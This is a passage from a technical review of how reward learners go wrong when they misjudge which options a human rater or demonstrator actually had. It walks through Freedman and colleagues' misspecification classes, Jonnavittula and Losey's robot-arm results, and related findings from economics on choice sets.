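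This evidence comes from travel and shopping, but chatbot data may have the same structure. Procaccia and colleagues mention that Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own topics. People with different tastes therefore probably saw different answers. A reward model may partly correct for this because its input includes the prompt, which gives some information about who wrote it.

### Outputs that nobody compared

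Preference labels contain information only about the differences between the outputs that raters compared. If the reward is a sum of separate features, any feature that both outputs share cancels out. So if both answers in every pair cite a source, or neither does, the labels contain no information about how much raters value sources. The reward model can still score an answer that cites a source against one that doesn't, but the citation's effect on the score will come from the defaults of the training method.

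The same problem can affect whole groups of outputs. If raters compare refusals only with refusals and helpful answers only with helpful answers, adding 10 to the reward of every refusal leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In practice, a neural network will still score refusals relative to helpful answers, based on how the texts resemble each other. Reward models trained on chatbot data rely heavily on this kind of extrapolation, because each answer often appears in only one comparison, as Procaccia and colleagues point out.

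An algorithm that selects which outputs to show can make matters worse if its model of the raters is wrong. In *Contextual Set Selection Under Human Feedback With Model Misspecification*, Yang, Sen and Sanghavi prove that an algorithm that is nearly optimal when a single reward explains all the feedback can fail catastrophically when no such reward exists, for instance because different reviewers judge different samples. They propose two alternatives with near-optimal guarantees, one of which doesn't require knowing how far the feedback departs from a single reward.

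When developers know which comparison is missing, adding it can take relatively few labels. If the existing labels determine the differences within the refusals and within the helpful answers, but not the gap between the two groups, even a million more labels within the groups would not determine that gap. 100 comparisons between closely matched outputs from the two groups would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.2.

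## When the assumed options differ from the rater's real ones

When a person demonstrates a task or edits a draft, her options aren't listed anywhere, so the learner has to assume what they were. Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the shopper overlooking the cheaper peanuts, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. The mistake may do no damage, or it may do so much that the learner infers the opposite of the rater's reward.

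### Two sets and five classes

Let C_H be the rater's real choice set and C_R the assumed one (H for "human", R for "robot"). If the rater picks something outside C_R, the learner can detect that its assumption is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on some safe default behaviour. They study the cases where the rater's choice lies in both sets and so doesn't reveal the error.

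They label each of these cases with a letter and a number. In class A, the best option across both sets, judged by the rater's true reward, is in both C_R and C_H. In class B, it is only in C_R, so the rater never had it. The number is 1 if C_R is a proper subset of C_H, 2 if C_R contains all of C_H and more, and 3 if each set contains an option the other lacks. Class B1 can't occur because a subset of C_H has no options that C_H lacks.

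Suppose a commuter has to cross a river, and her car is learning which routes she prefers. She likes the bridge best, then the tunnel, then the ferry, but she doesn't always know about all three.

| Class | Routes she knows | Routes the car assumes she knows | She takes | Belief in her true reward, real set | Belief in her true reward, assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Bridge, tunnel, ferry | Bridge, tunnel | Bridge | 88% | 73% |
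| A2 | Bridge, tunnel | Bridge, tunnel, ferry | Bridge | 73% | 88% |
| A3 | Bridge, tunnel | Bridge, ferry | Bridge | 73% | 88% |
| B2 | Tunnel, ferry | Bridge, tunnel, ferry | Tunnel | 73% | 50% |
| B3 | Tunnel, ferry | Bridge, tunnel | Tunnel | 73% | 27% |

The percentages are for a car that starts with two equally likely reward functions and applies the Boltzmann formula with beta = 1 to a single trip. The true reward function gives the bridge 2, the tunnel 1 and the ferry 0, and the other reverses the order.

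More trips help in only some of these classes. In A1, A2 and A3, the probability the car assigns to the true reward rises with every trip, though at different speeds. In B2 it stays at 50% however often she drives. In B3 each trip multiplies the odds against the true reward by 2.7, so after five trips the odds are about 150 to 1.

### Where the error enters

The choice set appears only in the denominator of the Bayesian update, so the whole error comes from there:

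$$\frac{P(r \mid c, C_R)}{P(r \mid c, C_H)} \;\propto\; \frac{\sum_{c' \in C_H} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}{\sum_{c' \in C_R} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The learner scores a candidate reward too low if that reward puts a high value on an option the rater never had, because the learner counts the option as one she turned down. The score is too high if the reward puts a high value on an option that she turned down but the learner left out, because the learner doesn't count that rejection against the reward.

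This accounts for every row of the table. In B2 the car wrongly infers that she rejected the bridge, which counts against the true reward. In B3 it makes the same mistake and also misses that she rejected the ferry, and both errors favour the reversed reward. In A2 the car wrongly infers that she rejected the ferry, but she would have rejected it if she had known about it, so the false assumption leads to the right conclusion and improves the inference.

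### The gridworld experiment

Freedman and colleagues measured these effects in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid. A robot starts in the upper left corner and can move one square at a time in any of eight directions. The episode ends when it reaches the goal in the lower right corner or after 35 steps. Each square contains between 0 and 1 unit of lava. The reward is 2.0 for reaching the goal, plus one weight times the lava encountered and another weight times the number of steps taken. The robot is given the value of the goal but not the two weights, and it starts with all their candidate values equally likely.

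For each world, the researchers collected every route that was best under at least one candidate reward. From these routes they drew six random pairs of sets for each class, giving 24 pairs per class across all worlds. A simulated human then demonstrated the best route in her real set. The robot updated its belief once with her real set and once with the assumed one, and the researchers computed the route with the highest average reward under each belief.

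Regret here is the true reward the robot earns with the correct set of options minus the true reward it earns with the assumed set. The baseline is therefore a robot that is given the correct set but must still infer the rater's reward. Regret can be negative, and zero regret doesn't mean the robot behaved well, because it may have learned little from her one demonstration with either set.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
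|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.0 | 24.7 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, because the wrong set usually shifted the robot's belief too little to change its route. But regret in the B3 exceptions could reach 24.7, about twelve times the reward for reaching the goal.

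The B2 and B3 means are imprecise. Their standard errors are 0.13 and 1.3, and neither mean is two standard errors above zero. In B3, the worst pair alone contributes 1.03 of the 2.059 mean, and the standard deviation is so large that at least one other pair must also have done very badly. Two or three of the 24 pairs probably account for most of the mean. The case that B3 is dangerous therefore rests on the mechanism, and these numbers illustrate how bad the results can get.

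The A2 figures are exact negatives of the A1 figures, which would not happen if the two were drawn independently at random. The researchers presumably took the A1 pairs and swapped the two sets, so A2 adds no independent evidence.

Freedman and colleagues also compared how confident the two beliefs were, using entropy, which measures how widely a belief is spread. They report that the robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options (A1) and underconfident when it assumed too many (A2). In the commuter example, however, the smaller set leaves the car less confident, at 73% instead of 88%, because it has fewer rejected options to learn from. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, also prove that assuming too many options leads to overconfidence when the rater always picks her best option. A reversed sign in Freedman and colleagues' entropy calculation would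 explain the conflict, though nothing in their paper confirms this. The regret figures don't depend on the entropy calculation.

### How the inferred reward gets reversed

Inference is worst when the rater's choice is, by her true reward, the worst option in the assumed set. Every comparison the learner infers from that choice is then evidence against her true reward.

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the true reward penalises both lava and time. The human has only two routes, both poor, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. They then try two assumed sets:

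- In the B2 version, the robot assumes that she had both of her real routes and several others. One of these is her other, worse route, so the robot correctly infers that she dislikes lava. But some of the others are shorter and have the same amount of lava as the route she took. The robot concludes that she likes long routes.
- In the B3 version, the assumed set leaves out her worse route. Her demonstration is now the longest in the set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she wants as much of both as possible.

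A robot that acts on the second belief wastes time and seeks out lava, which produces some regrets far higher than any in the other classes. The highest regret in B3 was 15 times the highest in B2 and 21 times the highest in A3.

The paper argues that only B3 allows a complete reversal. In A3 the rater picks the best option of all, so it can't be the worst in the assumed set unless it is the only one there. In B2 the assumed set includes everything she had, including whatever she rejected, so her choice can't be the worst. As the paper notes, the argument for B2 requires that she had at least two options. If she had only one, she rejected nothing, and her forced choice can be the worst in the assumed set even in B2. This happens to the shopper who sees one packet of peanuts if she would have liked the other packet better.

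How often a reversal happens depends on the size of the assumed set. If her choice is equally likely to have any rank below the top in a set of n options, it is the worst with probability 1/(n − 1), which is 100% for two options, 25% for five and about 1% for a hundred. Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming a large set partly for this reason, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. The paper doesn't report how large its random sets were, so the mean of 2.059 can't be applied to other problems.

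### Why some of the errors cancel out

The mirror image of A1 and A2 comes from a theorem. Let R(C, c) be the true reward that the robot earns if it sees the choice c and assumes that c came from the set C. If the human's real set is C_x and the robot assumes C_y, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(C_x, C_y) = R(C_x, c) - R(C_y, c),$$

where c is her choice from C_x. Now swap the sets, so that she chooses from C_y and the robot assumes C_x. If her choice from C_y is c′, the regret is

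$$\text{Regret}(C_y, C_x) = R(C_y, c') - R(C_x, c').$$

If the rater picks the same item from either set, then c′ = c and the second regret is the first with its sign reversed. If the two arrangements are also equally likely, an equally likely gain of the same size cancels each loss, so the expected regret is zero. The same proof works for entropy or any other measure that changes sign when the sets are swapped.

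Swapping the sets turns every A1 case into an A2 case. In both classes the rater has the best option overall and chooses it, so the condition holds. It also holds in A3, where a swap produces another A3 case. The mean regret of −0.001 in A3 is consistent with this, although the standard error is 0.12 with 24 pairs.

The condition fails in class B. In the B3 row of the commuter table, for example, the commuter knows the tunnel and the ferry, while the car assumes her options are the bridge and the tunnel. After a swap, she knows the bridge and takes it, but the car assumes her only options are the tunnel and the ferry. Her choice is impossible under that assumption, and the classification excludes such cases because the learner can detect them. The same happens with every B2 case. The arrangements that would have balanced the losses in class B all reveal the error, so nothing offsets the losses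 that remain undetected.

"Neutral in expectation" therefore describes an average over cases where the rater would pick the same item from either set. A developer can't choose to be in one of these cases, because that depends on the reward the developer is trying to learn. Suppose the commuter knows only the bridge and the tunnel, but the car assumes she also knows the ferry. If she likes the bridge best (class A2), the car assigns 88% probability to her true reward, compared with 73% if it had assumed the right set. If she has the reversed reward, she takes the tunnel but would have preferred the ferry (class B2), and the car assigns 50% to her true reward. Averaged over both rewards, the car assigns 69% to the true reward with the wrong set and 73% with the right one.

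If the rater chooses exactly as the learner's formula predicts, and her reward is drawn from the learner's prior, no assumed set of options can do better on average than the correct one. This follows from decision theory, because a learner with the correct set already acts on the best belief that her choice allows.

The theorem also requires errors in both directions to be equally common, which they probably aren't in practice. Robot learners usually assume that a person could have demonstrated any feasible route, so they almost always assume too many options. Even when expected regret is zero, individual gains and losses can be large, as the standard deviation of 0.49 in A1 and A2 illustrates.

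### A demonstrator who always finishes at the goal

Random option sets don't show which mistakes people would actually cause, so Freedman and colleagues built a fifth gridworld around a plausible mistake. People tend to think a task ends at its goal, so the simulated human considers only routes that finish there. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes she considered every route that is best under some candidate reward. In this world, the robot's assumption adds just one route, which avoids the lava altogether but never reaches the goal.

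The human never thinks of the lava-free route, so she demonstrates a long one that passes through lava to the goal. The robot assumes that she considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so it infers a badly wrong reward. The regret is 0.666, a third of the reward for reaching the goal. If the lava-free route is better under her true reward, as the paper implies, this is a case of B2, and its regret is almost three times the average for that class.

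Freedman and colleagues call this an outsized effect from a small false assumption. The two sets differ by a single route, but the resulting error in predicting her behaviour may be large. In row B3 of the commuter table, one missing route and one extra route make the car calculate a 73% chance that someone with her true reward takes the bridge, when the real chance is zero. Hong and Bhatia (2022) later proved, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the rater. This bound is reassuring only when that model is nearly right, and overlooking one option can make it very inaccurate.

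The goal example shows that a program can assume the wrong set of options because it and the person understand the task differently, even when nothing physically limited her choices. The example is a single hand-built world, so it doesn't show how often people's habits cause errors this large.

### How far the results reach

The experiments are small and favour the learner. Only two weights are unknown, the true reward is always among the candidates, and the simulated human never errs. The robot sees only one demonstration per test, so the experiments can't show how the harm changes with more data. The researchers acknowledge that drawing sets at random is unrealistic. They tested only demonstrations, though the framework covers other kinds of feedback.

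The simulated human always picks the best option in C_H, which hides a sixth kind of case. When that option is not in C_R, her choice immediately reveals the error to the learner. A real rater sometimes picks her second choice instead. If that option is in C_R, the learner can't detect the error and keeps using the wrong set until she picks the missing option.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, for ordinary preference labels, the question put to the rater fixes the choice set. The learner's assumption about that set can still be wrong. If a rater never scrolls down to the second answer, she has only one real option, but the learner assumes two. If she corrects a draft under time pressure, she may fix the spelling and have no time to replace a false citation. A learner that assumes she could have made any edit will infer that she was content with the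 citation. CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024) summarises a talk in which Freedman listed wrongly assumed choice sets among the problems of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Later theory papers have mostly cited the 2020 result without extending it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that little research exists on wrong models of the rater, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites Freedman and colleagues for the claim that assuming the wrong choice set can be catastrophic. The worked example in B3 supports that claim, but nobody has established how common catastrophic cases are.

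### Tests with people and language models

No published study appears to have tested the five classes with human raters or with language models. The nearest evidence comes from a robot arm study in which Jonnavittula and Losey had ten people steer the arm with a joystick that couldn't produce the movements they wanted. A learner that assumed these people could have shown any movement learned to copy their limitations. This situation matches class B2, but the study doesn't separate the classes or look for reversals.

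Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, found a similar effect when people controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moves only some of its joints at a time. A policy that imitated the demonstrators took 100 seconds to pick up an object and put it down, while a policy that learned only how close each state was to the goal, and found its own movements, took 12. The demonstrators moved slowly because of the joystick, not by choice. But the imitating policy copied their actions without inferring a reward, so the comparison doesn't measure the error in an inferred reward.

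A person may also have an option but overlook something important about it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who ignore some objects on the road. A driver who doesn't notice ice drives straight across it and risks sliding into a parked car. A learner that assumes she notices everything may conclude that she doesn't mind the risk. The drivers were simulated here too, even in the scenarios the researchers took from real traffic.

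For language models, the closest data concern raters who have both answers in front of them but can't give every difference the same attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta,$$

where Δ is the margin the rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention that this particular pair receives, and η is a default leaning, for example towards a familiar format. A result near 50% can therefore reflect low attention instead of a small margin.

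When raters notice some differences more easily than others, a reward model can rank the wrong answer first even if most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A, B and C would have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 if raters judged them carefully, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. A might then beat B and C 52.5% of the time each, while B beats C 62% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first even with unlimited labels, because B's average win rate is about 55% and A's is 52.5%.

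Xing looked for signs of this in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The margins weren't additive across pairs, as they would be under a single score, and the discrepancy was larger than sampling noise would explain. This is evidence against a single score, but it doesn't specifically support limited attention, because groups of voters with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

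*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test of whether Llama 3 models, used as raters, that prefer answer A to answer B in a list of three reverse that preference when the third answer is replaced. Both lists are known, so the test measures how the options affect the rater, not what happens when a learner is wrong about which options the rater had.

A direct test would take few resources. Developers could take lists of four answers, hide one or two at random from each rater, and fit one reward model to the lists raters saw and another to the full lists. The hidden answers would include some that raters would have liked best, so the comparison would cover B2. To cover B3, the assumed lists would also have to omit some answers that raters saw and rejected.

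## Whether to assume too many options or too few

A developer who can't find out what options a person really had must risk assuming either too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest assuming a large set, but Jonnavittula and Losey argue for a small one. They prove that a robot can become certain of the wrong reward if it assumes too many options, but at worst learns nothing if it assumes too few.

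Robot learning researchers usually assume large sets of options, and so do economists. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the most common approach is to assume that everyone could choose any feasible option, or any option in a known subset of the feasible ones.

Freedman and colleagues give two reasons to assume a large set of options. It makes class A2 more likely, in which the person has her best option and the learner only adds others she would have rejected. It also makes class B3 less likely, in which the learner can infer the reverse of what she wants. The first reason is weak, because the average gain they measured in A2 could easily be due to chance. A large set can also lead to class B2, in which it includes a better option that she never had. Whether it leads to A2 or B2 depends on what she could do, which the developer doesn't control.

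### What a perfect chooser's demonstration rules out

Jonnavittula and Losey assume in their first three propositions that the person always shows the best path she can, which means that beta tends to infinity. They also assume that the assumed set contains the path she showed, since the robot can always add it, and that no two paths have the same reward.

Under these assumptions, the probability of a demonstration given a candidate reward is 1 if that reward makes the demonstration the best path in the assumed set, and 0 otherwise.

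The first proposition compares the robot's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its belief, with that of an ideal learner that knows the real choice set. Each option added to the assumed set is another path that the demonstration has to beat, so enlarging the set can only rule out more rewards. A robot that assumes too many options therefore becomes too confident, and one that assumes too few becomes too cautious. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the robot initially considers the candidate rewards about equally likely. If the robot starts out 98% sure of one reward, a demonstration that rules out that reward leaves the robot less certain than before.

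According to the second proposition, a robot that assumes too many options can learn the wrong reward. The assumed set may contain a path that is better, under the person's true reward, than any path she could show. Her demonstration is then not the best path under that reward, so the robot gives the true reward zero probability. If some other reward makes her demonstration the best path, the robot can end up giving that reward all the probability.

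The third proposition covers the case where the robot assumes too few of the demonstrator's options. The path she shows is the best of all her options, so it is also the best of any subset that includes it. The true reward therefore always fits her demonstration and never loses probability. In the worst case, the assumed set contains only her demonstration, so every reward fits equally well and the robot's belief does not change.

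These results compare assumed sets that contain all of her options with assumed sets that contain only some of them. They don't cover sets that leave out some of her options and add others she didn't have, which led to the worst regret in Freedman and colleagues' study.

### The coffee example in numbers

In Jonnavittula and Losey's main example, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the best she can do is spill three quarters of the coffee. The robot considers two opposite rewards, "keep" and "spill", and initially treats them as equally likely.

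The paper doesn't calculate the resulting beliefs, so these numbers are an added illustration. Suppose "keep" is worth the share of coffee left in the cup, "spill" is worth minus that share, and beta is 5. The person can keep either 0% or 25%, and she shows 25%.

| Assumed options (share of coffee kept) | Belief in "keep" |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25% (her real options) | 78% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 8% |
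| 25% only | 50% |

If the assumed options are spread evenly around a middle value m, and she shows a share x, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

$$\frac{P(\text{keep})}{P(\text{spill})} = \exp\big(2\beta\,(x - m)\big).$$

The robot therefore treats a demonstration above the middle of the assumed set as evidence for "keep" and one below the middle as evidence for "spill". The middle of her real options is 12.5%, so 25% looks like an effort to save coffee. In the set of five, the middle is 50%, so the same demonstration looks like an effort to waste it. Adding only the 50% option to her real ones would move the middle to 25%, and the demonstration would then be evidence for neither.

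More demonstrations make the error worse. With the set of five, each further demonstration of 25% multiplies the odds in favour of "spill" by 12.

This is a case of class B2, and her choice isn't the worst in the assumed set, because emptying the cup is worse. Freedman and colleagues argue that this prevents a complete reversal. It gives little protection here, since "spill" only has to fit her choice better than "keep" does. The second proposition requires a reward that makes the demonstration the best option. Neither reward does, because a perfect chooser who wanted to spill the coffee would have emptied the cup. But the belief in "spill" still approaches 100% as beta rises, so the warning still applies.

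A robot that assigns 50% probability to each of the two rewards isn't necessarily safe either. Keeping the coffee and spilling it have the same expected reward, so a robot that has to carry the cup anyway has no reason to hold it level. Learning nothing is harmless only if the robot started with a sensible prior or if it stops and asks when it is unsure.

### Why the robot can't just wait

A robot could try to discover the person's options by collecting every path she shows. The fourth proposition shows why this can take too long. It drops the assumption of a perfect chooser and uses the Boltzmann formula, with the rewards of her n options scaled to run from 0 to 1. The probability that a given worst path appears at least once in N demonstrations is at most

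$$1 - \left(\frac{n - 2 + e^{\beta}}{n - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}.$$

With two options and beta at 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the demonstrator ever shows the worse one in 50 demonstrations. People demonstrate what they want the robot to learn, so they rarely show the bad options that the robot needs for comparison.

However, the result depends on how beta is scaled. Here a beta of 5 applies to the whole gap between her best and worst paths. In the calculation above, it applied to a difference of a full cup, and her two options differed by only a quarter of a cup. With that scaling, she would empty the cup in 22% of her demonstrations, and ten demonstrations would reveal that option 92% of the time. Waiting for demonstrations to reveal an option therefore fails mainly when people choose reliably.

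### Building a set from the demonstrations

Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot invent alternatives that are similar to what the person showed, or simpler. Their algorithm starts with an assumed set that contains only her demonstrations. It then generates alternatives to each one, adds them to the set, and updates the robot's belief with the Boltzmann formula. All the demonstrations share this one set. The alternatives are of three kinds:

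- *Noisy* alternatives bend the recorded path at random, to imitate small slips of the joystick.
- *Sparse* alternatives follow nearly the same path with less joystick input.
- *Consistent* alternatives follow nearly the same path with fewer changes of input, as if she had held the joystick steady.

The robot finds a sparse alternative by choosing the joystick inputs U that minimise

$$\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2,$$

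where ξ is her path, g(U) is the path that the inputs produce, and λ sets how much simplicity counts against similarity. For a consistent alternative, the second term penalises the change from each input to the next.

In the coffee example, the sloppier versions spill more than she did, so her demonstration is near the top of the assumed set, and the robot infers that she was trying to keep the coffee in the cup.

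The resulting set is not guaranteed to be an underestimate. The sparse and consistent alternatives come from joystick inputs, so she could in principle have produced them. But a noisy alternative is made by bending the path directly, so it may be a movement the joystick can't make, including one that holds the cup more level. The algorithm also assumes that her demonstrations are the best she can do. If she could have done better and chose not to, it may infer an aim she doesn't have.

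### Simulations and a ten-person study

The simulations limited what artificial people could see or do. In one world, the person could see lava only when it was close. In two others, where she balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft, she could change her input only every so often. In the fourth, she guided three cars through obstacles but could steer only one at a time. The researchers varied beta, wrote a short list of candidate rewards for each world, and compared their algorithm with three other learners. One used the real choice set, one assumed the person could show any path, and one used only noisy alternatives.

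Jonnavittula and Losey report that their algorithm recovered what the simulated people wanted. The learner that assumed every path was possible was more confident than the one that was given the real set, and the two learners with small sets were less confident. The simulated people chose imperfectly, so the first proposition seems to hold in more cases than its proof covers.

In the user study, ten students steered a seven-jointed arm with a joystick that moved in only two directions. Each task had a built-in difficulty. To drop rubbish into a bin, the arm had to rotate around an object, but participants could control only the arm's position. Stacking a marker required precision, but the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Participants gave three to five demonstrations of each task.

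The algorithm estimated the true reward more accurately than the two rival learners and had lower regret. Regret here is measured against the best path under the true reward, a stricter reference point than Freedman and colleagues use. Participants also rated the algorithm's behaviour higher in a survey (p < 0.01). Noisy alternatives alone weren't enough to reveal what participants meant.

The study shows that the method works when a known handicap keeps people from reaching their goal, as it did in all three tasks. No task included someone who could have done better but was content with what she showed, so the study doesn't measure how often the method would misread such a person. The researchers also say that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning and may depend on the environment.

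### Why the papers disagree about confidence

Freedman and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which assuming too few options leads to overconfidence and assuming too many leads to underconfidence. Across 24 pairs of sets, the average difference was more than five times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it. Their robot was also underconfident with the goal-biased human.

A reversed sign in their calculation would explain this, but it could also happen without a mistake. The first proposition assumes a perfect chooser, and at a finite beta, an added option can also make the learner less sure.

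In the coffee example with beta at 1, again with numbers that neither paper gives, a person who can keep either 0% or 100% chooses 100%. This raises the robot's belief in "keep" to 73%. If the robot wrongly assumes she could also have kept 75%, the belief is only 70%, because someone who wanted to keep the coffee might easily have picked 75%, which makes her choice of 100% weaker evidence. If the robot instead adds 25% to her options, the belief is 76%, because she now appears to have turned down another poor option.

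At a finite beta, the effect of a larger set depends on which options it adds. Freedman and colleagues filled their sets with routes that were each best under some candidate reward, while Jonnavittula and Losey's default learner considered every path. Freedman and colleagues don't report the beta they used, so we can't check whether this explains their result.

### When the person slips

Noise causes a more serious problem for small option sets. The third proposition protects the true reward because the person's choice is the best of her options. If she makes a mistake, she may choose a poor option, and the robot may have left out the worse ones it would need to interpret her choice.

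Suppose a person can keep 0%, 50% or 100% of the coffee. She wants to keep it all but demonstrates keeping 50% by mistake, which happens in about 8% of demonstrations when beta is 5. (These numbers are also an added illustration.) If the robot knows her real options, 50% is exactly in the middle, so its belief that she wants to keep the coffee stays at 50%. If it assumes her only options are 50% and 100%, that belief falls to 8%. This is the same error as in the original coffee example, but here the assumed set is too small.

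Whether more demonstrations correct the error depends on how the robot builds its set of options. Suppose the person gives 40 demonstrations, 37 showing 100% and three showing 50%. A robot that assumes the options are 50% and 100% every time counts 37 demonstrations for "keep" and three against, so it becomes almost certain of the right reward.

Suppose instead that the robot assumes 100% is her only option and adds any other option she shows. When she shows 100%, the set has one option and the robot learns nothing. When she slips, the set becomes 50% and 100%, and she appears to have turned down the better option. The robot therefore learns only from her three slips, which put the odds at about 1,800 to 1 in favour of "spill". Adding the demonstrated path to the set is harmless with a perfect chooser, as Jonnavittula and Losey assume, but not with one who sometimes slips, as she does.

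*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) illustrates this failure with simulated travellers who chose among 15 paths through a small road network. The travellers disliked travel time, with a true weight of −2.00. The tutorial then estimates that weight from assumed sets of paths of different sizes, adding the chosen path whenever it was missing.

| Assumed set | Estimated weight on travel time |
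|---|---|
| Best 5 paths, plus the chosen one | +3.35 |
| Best 8 paths, plus the chosen one | +2.00 |
| Best 12 paths, plus the chosen one | −2.06 |
| All 15 paths | −2.15 |

With the two smallest sets, the travellers appeared to prefer long journeys. A slow path entered the set only when someone had taken it, so travellers chose it every time it appeared. Data from more travellers would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The set of 12 gave a nearly correct estimate because the three missing paths were so slow that hardly anyone took them.

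Language-model developers could run into the same problem if they treat each edit as a choice between the draft and the edited version. They would count an edit made by mistake as an improvement and ignore a draft that someone read and left alone.

Losey's laboratory later handled slips differently. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) treat actions close to the demonstrated one as actions the person may have meant, whereas the earlier algorithm treats similar paths as options the person turned down. Their robot adjusts each action within a chosen radius to find a simple policy that explains all the demonstrations. They recommend a small radius for experts and a larger one for beginners, though a larger radius risks drifting away from what people showed.

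In tests that included data from 20 human demonstrators, the method generally learned better policies than the alternatives it was compared with. But it copies behaviour without inferring a reward, and it assumes that everyone is trying to teach the same task. It would probably not help with the coffee cup, because if the joystick tilts the cup in every demonstration, the tilt is consistent and looks intended.

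### When a small set is safe under noise

Economists have studied this question for decades because they rarely know which products a shopper considered. Their main result, from Daniel McFadden in 1978, applies to people who choose according to the Boltzmann formula. That formula implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a researcher can estimate a person's preferences from part of her real choice set, but not from a set that includes options she never had.

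Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, measured the error caused by assuming that people have more options than they do. They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five products, then estimated how much these people cared about a product's main feature, assuming that everyone had all five products. The estimate was off by 11% when 10% of people were missing one random product, by 36% when half were missing one, and by 57% when 30% had only two of the five.

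These errors made people seem to care less than they did, but they didn't reverse the preference. Removing products at random often takes away ones that a person wouldn't have chosen. In a similar simulation, 10% of people lost their favourite product, which was much better than their next choice. The error was 37%, more than three times the error from removing a random product. The coffee example is an extreme version of this, in which the person lacks every option above 25%.

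The survey also tested small sets made up of products each person had chosen at some point. These sets produced errors of at most 1.3%.

However, Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that a set isn't safe just because it contains only real options. How the researcher picked it also matters. If D is the reduced set and π(D | j) is the probability of ending up with D when the person chose j, the correct formula is

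$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(i) + \log \pi(D \mid i)\big)}{\sum_{j \in D} \exp\big(\beta\, r(j) + \log \pi(D \mid j)\big)}.$$

The extra terms cancel if π(D | j) is the same for every option j in D. This holds when the researcher takes the chosen option and adds others at random, with equal probability, from the person's real choice set. It fails in the road example, where the set includes a slow path only if the person took one.

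In *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) accept the point and require that the set would have been the same whichever of its members the person had chosen. A fixed part of the person's real choice set meets this requirement. They also note that breaking this rule did little harm in their simulations, probably because those sets drew on ten choices per person, so a product that someone chose once also appeared among the rejected options on other occasions. Guevara shows that the correction shrinks as the number of past choices grows, provided that the person's tastes, options and the options' features stay the same.

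Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm also pools a person's demonstrations into one set, which should give it some of the same protection, although it has only three to five demonstrations per task to pool.

### Which way to err

Assuming a small set of options is better when the person is reliable, something probably kept her from doing what she wanted, and the developer knows a few things she certainly could have done. The joystick studies fit this description. The developer should fix the set in advance or draw it at random from options she is known to have had, and accept that the robot will learn slowly.

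Assuming a large set of options is better when the person could probably do whatever she liked best, as an expert with good controls can. Most of the added options are then ones she would have rejected anyway, and her rejecting them is evidence of what she prefers. A large set may also be safer when the developer would have to guess which few options she had. A bad guess can include an option she didn't have and leave out one she rejected (class B3). Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee doesn't apply to such a set, even if it is small.

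With enough data, a developer can test whether a set of options is too large. If a large set and a smaller one both contain only real options, and people follow the Boltzmann formula, the two sets should give the same estimate apart from chance. Crawford and colleagues applied this test to chocolate purchases. The average weight on price was −1.74 when they assumed people considered every product, and −0.78 when they used only products each person had bought before. For 66% of the people, the two estimates differed significantly (p < 0.01).

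The complete set probably included chocolate that many shoppers never considered. But the estimates would also differ if the shoppers' choices didn't follow the Boltzmann formula, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations. The test also needs far more choices from each person than the handful of demonstrations a robot usually gets.

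## Inferring a reward when the options are unknown

A developer who doesn't know what options a person had can avoid relying on a single guess about them. The developer can estimate the limits on the person's options from the same choices used to infer the reward. Alternatively, the developer can make a weak assumption, such as a minimum number of options, and keep every reward that fits the choices under that assumption.

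### Estimating skill along with the reward

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, had a learner infer how skilled a person is while it inferred what she wants. Skill here means how reliably she picks the actions that serve her own goal, so it amounts to beta. (The paper uses the letter for a temperature, which is the inverse.) Ghosal and colleagues measured beta separately, by giving people a known reward. Here the learner has only the demonstrations, and it applies Bayes' rule to pairs of a candidate reward and a candidate beta:

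$$P(r, \beta \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(\text{demonstrations} \mid r, \beta)\, P(r, \beta).$$

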